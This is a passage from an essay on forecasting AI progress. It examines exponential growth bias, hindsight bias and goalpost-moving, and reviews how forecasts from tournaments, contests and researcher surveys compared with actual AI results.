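| 100% | $1.05 million | About $20,000 | 92% |

In the top row, $3 is exactly what someone would get by adding ten cents a year and ignoring the interest on the interest. METR's long-run trend, growth of 3.6 times a year, is faster than anything in the table and close to Meikle's 250% condition, in which 99% of people guessed too low. But 20 years of growth at 250% turns a dollar into $76 billion, while the AI forecasts in dispute cover only a few years, so people's errors about AI are likely to be much smaller than those in the laboratory.

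### Savings and debts

The bias probably costs people most through compound interest. The economists Stango and Zinman, quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, define it as a tendency to "linearize exponential functions". McKenzie and Liersch (2011), in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, found that most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years, and so grossly underestimated what they would have at retirement. This mistake makes saving seem less worthwhile and loans less dangerous than they are. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, connect the same error to slow reactions to pandemics and climate change.

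People are also bad at noticing when they need help estimating exponential growth. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) found that the amount people would pay for help with the arithmetic was only weakly related to how much it would have improved their answers. Training in mathematics does not reliably remove the bias. Confidence in a gut feeling about growth is therefore poor evidence that the feeling is right.

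### Covid, and what reduces the error

One objection to these experiments is that expecting growth to slow down is often sensible. Participants who gave low answers may have assumed that somebody would do something about the pollution, even when they were told to imagine that nothing would be done. Research on Covid partly avoids this objection because it also covered past growth, and expecting a future slowdown can't explain mistakes about the past. In March 2020, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans how case numbers had changed over the preceding days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). Participants described something close to linear growth, though cases had been doubling about every three days.

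Briefly warning people that many misjudge exponential growth, and telling them the doubling time, brought their estimates closer to the real curve and raised their support for social distancing. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* found that breaking the calculation into steps also helped.

The wording of the question makes a large difference to how well people judge exponential growth. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes an experiment in which a country starts with 974 cases and reaches about a million in 30 days. Some participants learned that cases grew by 26% a day, and others learned the equivalent, that cases doubled every three days. Some estimated the number of cases, and others estimated the time until cases reached a given level.

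| What participants had to estimate | Share biased, given the growth rate | Share biased, given the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 90% | 67% |
| Time to reach a level | 42% | 21% |

People showed the least bias when they were given a doubling time and asked for a date. AI forecasting often fits this case, because METR publishes a doubling time and forecasters mostly ask for a date. Someone who has only noticed that chatbots are better than last year has neither the growth rate nor the doubling time.

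People can underestimate exponential growth more when they see more data points. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, gave 128 students three, five or seven points from the same curve. The predictions of students who saw seven points were about a third as large as those of students who saw three, probably because the steps between neighbouring points looked smaller. If this carries over to AI, people who try every new model may underestimate progress more than people who look once a year.

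People also predict exponential change better when they see a falling quantity instead of a rising one. When Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students falling series, the best quarter predicted them correctly and most of the others improved a great deal. One could present AI progress this way. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a training run that needs 100 units of computing power today would need about 17 in a year, 3 in two years and half a unit in three.

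### Whether logarithmic charts help

A logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into a straight line, and people are good at extending straight lines. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended linear trends precisely and with almost no bias. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler and colleagues, 2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked for the number of cases on day 30. Estimates were much more accurate on logarithmic charts, and about right for the slowest-growing virus.

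*The exponential growth bias in graphs* found that logarithmic and linear scales can still each strongly distort readers' conclusions when used in the wrong context. Suppose a system has gone from 1% to 10% of the level that a milestone requires. A logarithmic chart would show it halfway from 1% to the milestone. This correctly reflects the time remaining if the trend holds, but a reader could easily think the system can already do half the work.

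So METR's usual chart probably protects its readers from exponential growth bias. It gives them no protection against a bend in the trend.

### Experiments about AI itself

*Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024) applied this research to AI. According to the University of Kansas press release *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, Meikle and Bonner ran two experiments with several hundred Americans. They concluded that people underestimate AI because of the bias, and also reject unwelcome consequences of growth rates that they predicted themselves. The press release accidentally illustrates the problem by giving the value of a penny doubled 64 times as "more than 184 billion dollars", when 2⁶⁴ cents is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

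Meikle's dissertation tested both ideas in more detail. In September 2017, 213 people estimated when computers would be able to do 12 tasks, or had already done them. Computers had clearly done four of these, but the median answer for each of the four was a future year. A computer had beaten professional poker players that year, but the median guess was 2020. Meikle dates computers' ability to identify types of cancer to 2016, but the median guess was 2030, and 15% of people answered "never".

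These people did underestimate AI, but the result does not show that exponential growth bias was the reason. Meikle did not measure how well the same people judged growth, and someone who had missed the news about poker would have given the same answer. In another of the studies, Meikle predicted that the public would expect AI milestones later than experts did, but found the opposite. Each of 388 members of the public answered one of two questions that experts had also answered. Some estimated when AI would have an even chance of doing most human jobs as well as a typical person. Their median answer was 2040, and the experts' was 2045. The rest estimated when a computer would have an even chance of passing an hour-long Turing test, in which it has to pass for a person in conversation. Their median was 2030, and the experts' was 2040. However, the experts had answered four to eight years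 before the public did, so the two groups were not judging the same evidence.

### Resisting one's own forecast

Meikle tested whether people reject what follows from their own assumptions by asking 802 participants how much more intelligent humans are than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers improve each year. Participants then read what their two answers implied 50 years ahead and rated their agreement with the result from 1 to 7. For example, someone who put humans 1,000 times ahead and chose 50% annual growth would read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. A comparison group answered the same questions about chimpanzees.

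The chimpanzee group is a useful comparison because anyone who doubts that growth can continue for 50 years, or that intelligence comes in multiples, should doubt it for both species. Agreement averaged 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among the 318 people who chose growth of 50% a year or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89.

People do seem more reluctant to accept that computers will overtake humans, but the effect is small. Whether the question named humans or chimpanzees accounted for about 1% of the variation in answers, and 3% among those who chose fast growth. Even in the human group, the average answer was slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so "reject" is too strong a word for the typical response. The comparison is also imperfect, because people chose their own starting points and may have put computers closer to chimpanzees than to humans, in which case the two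 groups were judging different numbers.

Meikle got somewhat larger effects by changing only the consequences. In a study of 639 people, some read that by 2060 computers would be able to do most human tasks. Others read the same prediction with an added consequence, either freedom for people to pursue their passions or mass unemployment. Across four predictions of this kind, agreement averaged 4.16 with no added consequence, 4.15 with a good one and 3.66 with a bad one. The drop is modest, about 0.4 standard deviations. People may also have had good reasons to find some of the bad consequences, such as a ban on human driving by 2040, less likely.

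Meikle expected fast growth and bad consequences to reinforce each other, making people especially unwilling to accept rapid change for the worse. A study of 909 people found no such effect, though a larger study might have detected one.

### What the bias can and cannot explain

Participants in the bank experiment knew the interest rate, so anyone could work out the right answer. Nobody knows the corresponding rate for AI over the next five years, and people disagree about whether AI ability will keep growing exponentially. A person who expects slow progress may be misjudging an exponential, or may have a reason to think that growth will slow down. Exponential growth bias can explain why people underestimate AI progress, but separate evidence is needed to show that they do.

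Asking people for a doubling time often helps distinguish a mistake about exponential growth from a disagreement about the evidence. Suppose someone accepts that time horizons will keep doubling every four months but thinks a month-long horizon is ten years away. That person has made an arithmetical mistake, and the calculation should change their mind. Someone who replies that the doubling won't continue, or that horizons on tidy tasks are the wrong measure, has not made that mistake. Naam and the Pennsylvania researchers raise objections of this kind. They calculate with exponentials as easily as their opponents do, so accusing them of misjudging exponential growth does not answer their arguments.

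Expecting exponential growth to slow down can also be sensible. Schonger and Sele (2021) note in *Intuition and exponential growth* that logistic models may describe such growth better over the long run. If 974 cases kept doubling every three days, they would exceed the population of the United States in 55 days. A participant who gave a low answer got the mathematics wrong, but that answer might have been a fairly good forecast of actual cases.

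### Expecting too much from a curve

People sometimes overestimate exponential growth. Schonger and Sele also tested a slower epidemic, in which 974 cases doubled every eight days and reached about 13,000 after 30 days. Participants who were told the doubling time gave a median answer of 15,000, and only 41% of them guessed too low. That epidemic doubled 3.75 times, and a month-long time horizon is about 3.4 doublings away, so someone who knows METR's doubling time has little reason to suspect that they are greatly underestimating growth up to that milestone.

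People also make errors when they calculate exponential growth. Mother Jones (2009) reported an experiment in which about 90% of people underestimated how much an economy would grow in 25 years at 5% a year. The blogger who wrote the article had guessed that it would double every 12 years and so roughly quadruple. The actual doubling time is about 14 years, and the economy would grow 3.4-fold. Kucharski recommends the rule of 72 in *Exponentially counterintuitive*: dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time. Using this rule would have corrected the blogger's guess, but no such rule gives the doubling time of AI ability in 2028.

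Trusting a growth rate has sometimes worked well. Meikle describes how biologists in 1990 planned to read the human genome within 15 years, although they had read only one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. They expected computers to get exponentially faster, and they finished in 13 years.

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, told Meikle that self-driving cars would probably drive 90% of the miles in the United States by "2025 or 2030", and considered this more pessimistic than most experts' view. The median answer from 100 members of the public was 2055. Meikle took this difference as a sign that the public would be surprised by how soon such cars became common. But 2025 has passed and people still drive nearly all of those miles, so the public's guess may turn out to be closer.

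## Why today's systems may look weak in retrospect

People who expect advanced AI soon often add that today's systems will look primitive in a few years, which is very likely true. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, the best system two years from now will have a horizon 64 times as long as today's. But that would be true whether the milestone that matters is two doublings away or 20, so it doesn't show that the milestone is near.

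Chess programs have looked weak in retrospect both before and after they overtook people. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete program, from 1957, was rated roughly 800, a human beginner's level. Programs took nearly 50 more years to surpass every human player. In 2006, the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human rating before or since. By 2020, the best program was rated 3558, and the rating formula gives Rybka an expected score of about 2% against it.

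A separate claim is that once AI can do something, people forget how unlikely it seemed beforehand, so they never learn from having been surprised. If this is right, someone could watch AI exceed their expectations year after year and still not raise them.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff introduced the standard experiments in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003). Students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Four other groups did the same after reading which outcome had happened, but three of those groups were given a false outcome.

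Students who had read no outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34%, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21% to 38%. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely after reading that it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. False outcomes had this effect as well, so the increase cannot be explained simply by students learning something true about colonial wars.

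Fischhoff then asked new groups to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. This barely reduced the gap, which was still 9.2 points. In a related study, people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union and later tried to recall their predictions. When they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

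Later reviews found that hindsight bias has a modest effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) put the correlation at 0.17 and estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on the task. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which is close to the first result, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, FORRT's entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 experiments, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts.

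Nobody seems to have measured hindsight bias in judgements about AI progress, so its strength there is a guess. The laboratory effect is probably too small to explain why some people are never impressed. Learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds that Fischhoff's students gave it, and multiplied them by 3.5 in the most extreme case. By the same multipliers, someone who thought a new AI ability had a 5% chance of arriving this year would look back on it as a 9% chance, or 16% at most, and should still find its arrival surprising.

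Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, report that a surprising outcome strengthens the bias only if people find a coherent explanation for it. Such explanations are easy to find with AI, for example that the model had memorised the answers or that the test was easier than it looked, so surprising AI results may strengthen the bias.

Hindsight bias can mislead both sides of the dispute about AI. People who now find it obvious that computers would learn to write essays, or that self-driving cars would come late, learn too little from those outcomes. Fischhoff argues that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them see little reason to change the rules they use to predict the future.

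Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), but helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might. A written forecast makes that reconstruction much easier. After the language models of 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, the AI blog Planned Obsolescence urged them to register their forecasts for 2024 and 2025.

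### Moving the goalposts

People who explain away a success often then change what they count as intelligence. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from a 2026 book, repeats an old adage that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". The habit predates modern AI. According to *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), intelligence tests of the 1930s emphasized numerical calculation, but psychologists gave it less weight as calculating machines developed.

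The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin looked for a similar shift in an experiment with about 800 people, according to Stanford GSB, Monin's business school. Half read an article about the AI revolution and half read one about trees. Those who read about AI rated personality, morality and relationships as more essential to being human than the other group did. But they did not rate traits that AI shares, such as logic and language, as any less essential, the two psychologists write in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. Participants rated what is essential to being human, not to being intelligent, so this is only indirect evidence that people raise their standards for intelligence as AI improves.

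Steve Newman's *The AI Progress Paradox* (Second Thoughts, 2023) defends changing the standards for machine intelligence after AI meets them. People once assumed that a computer would need general intelligence to play chess, because the only known chess players were humans, who have it. Then programs played well by searching through possible moves, which showed that chess does not require general intelligence. Newman thinks GPT-4 showed something similar about the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American school pupils take for college credit. Five years earlier, almost anyone would have said that a top mark required substantial reasoning, but shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge turned out to be enough.

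On this view, some problems only become visible as people solve parts of them. Self-driving cars made astounding progress, yet new problems kept pushing back the point at which they would be finished. A car has to stay in its lane before its makers can find out how it copes with rubbish blowing across the road, and it has to drive many miles before it meets a fire crew. Newman knew of nobody who had foreseen that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. One car drove into a construction site and stopped in wet concrete.

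This is a good argument, and hindsight bias does not undermine it. Roese and Vohs point out that using an outcome to decide what to do next is ordinary learning. The mistake is to think one could have known the outcome beforehand. So we can fairly say that chess turned out not to need general intelligence, but not that this was always clear.

When a system passes a test of general ability and people then stop counting the test, whether the change is fair depends on what else the system can do. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess, so people were right to stop treating chess as a sign of general ability. A similar change is harder to justify for a model that passes exams, writes software and analyses experiments.

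Part of Newman's list of what AI lacked is now out of date. In 2023, AI was succeeding at tasks that a qualified person could do in a few minutes, in a single pass, with no background knowledge of the job. Newman did not expect larger versions of the same models to get much beyond this, and thought AGI was decades away. The leading time horizon measured by METR has since reached about 16 hours, so AI is no longer confined to short tasks. It is harder to judge whether AI can now do work that requires background knowledge, because METR still compares AI with people who are new to a project.

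Taken too far, Newman's argument can be used to explain away any AI success. Milestones based on the work a system can do, such as the Automated Coder, avoid this problem because they do not depend on how intelligence is defined.

### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Newman warns against reading too much into what AI can do. Erdil's (2025) essay for Epoch AI, *What AI can currently do is not the story*, gives the same warning about what it cannot do. Erdil thinks extending a trend works well for tasks that AI already does with minimal competence, but there is no trend to extend for tasks it cannot do at all. If the present level is zero, the formula for the time to a threshold gives an infinite wait, however soon the ability may arrive.

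Erdil's main evidence is how poorly some earlier forecasts have held up. In 2013 Frey and Osborne, two researchers who estimated which jobs computers could take over, assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning removed that requirement. Economists then began to describe AI as a source of cheap predictions, which fit the systems of 2012 to 2019 but not the ones that write text and produce images. A 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, omitted question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities that people noticed most in 2025.

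A forecast can contain the same mistake without mentioning any particular ability. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, AI could affect about 20% of tasks, automating them would pay in 23% of those cases, and each would then cost about 15% less:

0.20 × 0.23 × (1/0.85 − 1) ≈ 0.8%

The first two numbers describe the AI of about 2023. If AI could affect 60% of tasks and automation were profitable in 70% of cases, the same calculation would give more than 7%. The result therefore depends mostly on whether AI learns to do new things, which the calculation leaves out.

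To forecast when AI will gain abilities it lacks, Erdil would start from the human brain, which proves that those abilities are possible with limited resources. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ by the age of 30, and the largest training runs passed that total around 2023. But AI still lacks a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most about 10⁴⁵ operations, and AI developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. Erdil treats each tenfold increase from there to 10⁴⁵ as equally likely to be the one that produces such a method. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover 3 of the 15 to 19 tenfold increases remaining, which gives a 16% to 20% chance of success by then. Erdil halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, but thinks the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly higher, because developers can make up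 for a worse learning method with more computing power.

The 10% figure depends on spreading the probability evenly over the steps, and nobody has much evidence for or against that. Erdil has a stronger case that AI's current limits are a poor guide to what it will be unable to do in ten years. But the examples are mostly abilities that arrived sooner than people expected, and a fair count would include those that arrived late, such as driving. The essay also doesn't support simply extending METR's curve, since Erdil advises against relying on the present rate of progress for forecasts more than a few years ahead.

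### Is the human range narrow?

AI might also look weak until shortly before it overtakes everyone because people judge intelligence on a narrow scale. *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that people deal only with other people, so the distance from a village idiot to Einstein seems enormous to them. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are close together.

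According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, some people infer that getting a machine from the bottom of the human range to the top should take little extra work, because human brains are nearly identical compared with those of other animals. On this view, a machine might look stupid for decades and then pass everyone in a very short time.

AI Impacts, a research group, has tested this against history by working out how long machines took to cross the range of human performance at particular tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives the figures for Go, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives those for labelling photographs.

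| Task | Machines reached | Machines matched or passed the top human standard | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner level, 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Good amateur level, 1952 | 1994 | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner level, by 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained level, 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

The board games are evidence against the argument. Chess programs did not move through the human range especially fast. They gained an average of 43 rating points a year while they were in it and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, after they had passed it.

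Labelling photographs fits the argument better, since machines took at least 14 years to reach the untrained human level and only three more to pass the trained one. But the range of human skill measured was very small. The untrained level was the median error rate of five people, 19%, and the trained level was the 5.1% error rate of the better of two people who had learned many of the categories. Nobody devotes a career to this task as grandmasters do to chess. AIhub also reports that humans still outperformed object-recognition models in real-world applications, so doing well on the test did not mean seeing as well as people do.

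AI's rise past human ability can look slow or sudden, depending on where one starts counting. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs took 20 years to get from losing to children, even with a large head start, to beating any human. But they went from never having beaten a professional to beating the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in about six months. Someone who asks only whether AI can do a job as well as a good professional may therefore get little warning, even if overall progress is slow.

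AI could also cross the human range much faster now than chess programs did. If the computing power available to chess programs doubled every two years from 1957 to 2006, they crossed that range in about 25 doublings. Effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, now grows by nearly four doublings a year on the estimate given earlier, so 25 doublings would take a little over six years rather than 49. This comparison is rough, and it overstates the speed-up because it counts better algorithms for today's AI but not for chess programs, which also benefited from them.

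AI Impacts warns that most of its cases are board games and that general intelligence may behave differently. The argument also assumes that one can rank minds on a single scale, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions. A model that knows more than any person but makes mistakes a child would not make has no obvious place on it. AI may cross the human range at different times for different skills rather than all at once.

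### Which weaknesses are informative

Low scores on a single test are the weakness least useful for predicting future progress. Language models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles rose from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, and many people concluded that real progress would take years, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts, but OpenAI's o3 scored 76% that December.

A leap in scores like this can happen while ability grows steadily. Epoch AI's formula for benchmark scores predicts about 5% on ARC-AGI for a model of ability 131 and 72% for a model of ability 150. If ability grows by 15 points a year, that gain takes about 15 months. The age of the weakness did not help predict the leap either, since Lindy's law gives a weakness that has lasted four years an 80% chance of lasting another year.

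Basic blunders are also poor evidence if each new model makes fewer of them. For example, repeated failed actions nearly vanished between GPT-4 and o1. A weakness is more informative if it has hardly changed while models improved at nearly everything else.

AI has been weak at handling physical objects. AI Impacts cites an estimate by robotics researcher Aaron Dollar that 20 years of progress in robotic grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* noted that AI had begun writing school essays but still could not fold laundry, and Obsolete's book places AI's ability to deal with the real world well below human level. Erdil's explanation is that people have highly efficient methods for perceiving and moving but not for scientific reasoning, so AI has less to catch up with in science. This weakness is a reason to expect delays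 in automating work in warehouses and homes, but it matters much less for automating coding or AI research, most of which happens on computers.

The last step to full reliability has also been slow. Self-driving cars did well in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, but they still need some human help. Other milestones that require removing people altogether may be slow to reach for the same reason. This concern applies less to software than to driving, because tests catch many software mistakes and a programmer can undo most of the others, while a single driving mistake can kill.

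Poor research judgement would matter most for the Superhuman AI Researcher, but METR's tests of research judgement cover only about a year, and the models improved over that year. It is too early to say whether this weakness will last.

The inability of AI systems to build up experience in a job has been documented for longer. In 2023 Newman saw no reason why making language models larger would give them long-term memory. Three years later, Obsolete's book compares the best models to a consultant whom a client can hire only once. Each consultant can read the notes that earlier ones left, but does a limited amount of work before a new one takes over. Over roughly the same period, the time horizon of the leading model on METR's tasks grew about 240-fold. That growth evidently did not depend on solving the experience problem, so a longer horizon is weak evidence that AI can replace someone who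 has spent years learning a job.

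## How earlier forecasts of AI progress turned out

Since 2021, forecasts of AI's test scores have mostly been too low. Forecasts of robots and self-driving cars have more often been too optimistic, and forecasts of AI's wider effects have missed in both directions. Because the errors vary in direction, forecasters can't correct them all by moving every date earlier or every date later.

### The 2022 tournament

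From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, one of the largest tests of such forecasts. Its 169 participants were experts in subjects such as AI and climate change, or superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probability each group gave to what AI went on to achieve.

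| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The probabilities are low, but all four results depended on how fast language models would improve. Anyone who misjudged that was likely to miss all four, so these were not four independent mistakes.

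The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

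The experts and superforecasters may have underestimated how much companies would spend on AI. Both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. But by 2023, AI companies were already earning enough to pay for runs of more than $100 million, as Nardo (2026) notes in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. A reader commented under the Planned Obsolescence article that the experts' estimates were much higher at first, and that they lowered them after discussing the question with the superforecasters.

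Individual participants also did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median showed no sign of beating the trend rule. These results give some support to extrapolation, but less than they seem to, because the rules did well partly on questions about unlikely events that never happened and quantities that, unlike AI ability so far, change slowly.

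### Forecasts of test scores

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran in mid-2021. They predicted the best scores that AI models would reach on benchmarks by June 2022. They expected the top score on MMLU to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%. On MATH they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. Steinhardt's own MATH forecast was lower than theirs.

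Extending the existing curve would not have improved forecasts of progress on the MATH test. When the test came out in January 2021, the best model scored about 7%, and its creators found that scores rose very slowly as models got larger. They thought substantial progress would need better algorithms.

Steinhardt's next forecast, made in mid-2022 for scores in July 2023, was much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle of the expected range.

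A larger group predicted AI progress in 2025 fairly well. Around the start of that year, the website AI Digest asked people to predict scores on five tests related to AI research. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions of 421 forecasters with the results.

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
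| SWE-bench Verified (real bug fixes) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters did not extend the existing trend, while others thought AI companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

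Half of these forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so they were not a typical group. But those who expected this by 2030 predicted the test scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. In the tournament, too, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk. A good short-term record therefore does little to show who is right about advanced AI. Someone can expect fast gains on tests and still think advanced AI is decades away, as Erdil does.

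Forecasts for 2026 were too low again. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own, with the results. In August 2025, Todd forecast that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by the end of 2026, a higher score than most forecasters expected. Models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and they reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

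Todd blames two mistakes. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the older trend and the faster one seen since 2024, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth would last. Todd also overlooked that steady progress can raise a low score from 10% to 20% in the time it took to go from 2% to 4%.

Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest contest, made a similar compromise. On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The forecast was a little above METR's long-run trend, to allow for the possibility that growth had sped up. METR then estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Weeks after making the forecast, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that it was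 much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

Cotra's new guess could be too high. If the horizon was 16 hours in early May and doubled every four months, it would be about 60 hours at the end of December. METR's 228 tasks cannot reliably measure horizons that long, so they cannot show which of Cotra's forecasts was closer.

### Surveys of AI researchers

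AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It asks them to estimate when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when there will be the same chance for every occupation. The first three rows of the table come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), and the last comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

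| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 18 years earlier over about two and a half years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved even further, from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of experts and found that all five had moved their estimates earlier, though none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

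The large revisions to forecasts in one direction show that progress surprised many researchers. The earlier forecasts may still prove right, since nobody yet knows when machines will do every task.

The pattern is less clear over a longer period. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median answer was 2040–2050. Müller and Bostrom surveyed different groups than AI Impacts did and asked about a less demanding level of AI, so the dates are not directly comparable. Still, the 2024 answer of 2042 is no earlier than the dates some experts gave more than a decade before.

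Researchers also became less optimistic about many specific tasks. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, they predicted later dates for 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey. The predicted dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants also moved later, but the date for automating AI researchers moved earlier.

The dates themselves deserve little trust because they depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, but in 2024 the researchers predicted that machines would reach the occupation milestone 56 years after the task milestone. In 2023, researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 34 years, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities implied 17 years. Changes between surveys are more informative because AI Impacts kept the questions nearly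 the same.

The sample has gaps too. In the latest survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds participants.

AI has already reached some of the nearer milestones, so those forecasts can be checked. Planned Obsolescence judges the 2016 forecasts reasonably well calibrated overall, although game playing and robotics advanced more slowly than researchers expected and language more quickly. The forecasts in the 2022 survey were worse. Researchers expected AI to need years before it could write a good high-school history essay or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

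The largest miss so far is in mathematics. In December 2024, the median researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027, and he reports that it solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. The next month, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems (Zvi, *AI #189*), and in November Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis (Zvi, *AI #196*). In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts had given AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, but another quarter had given it only 30%.

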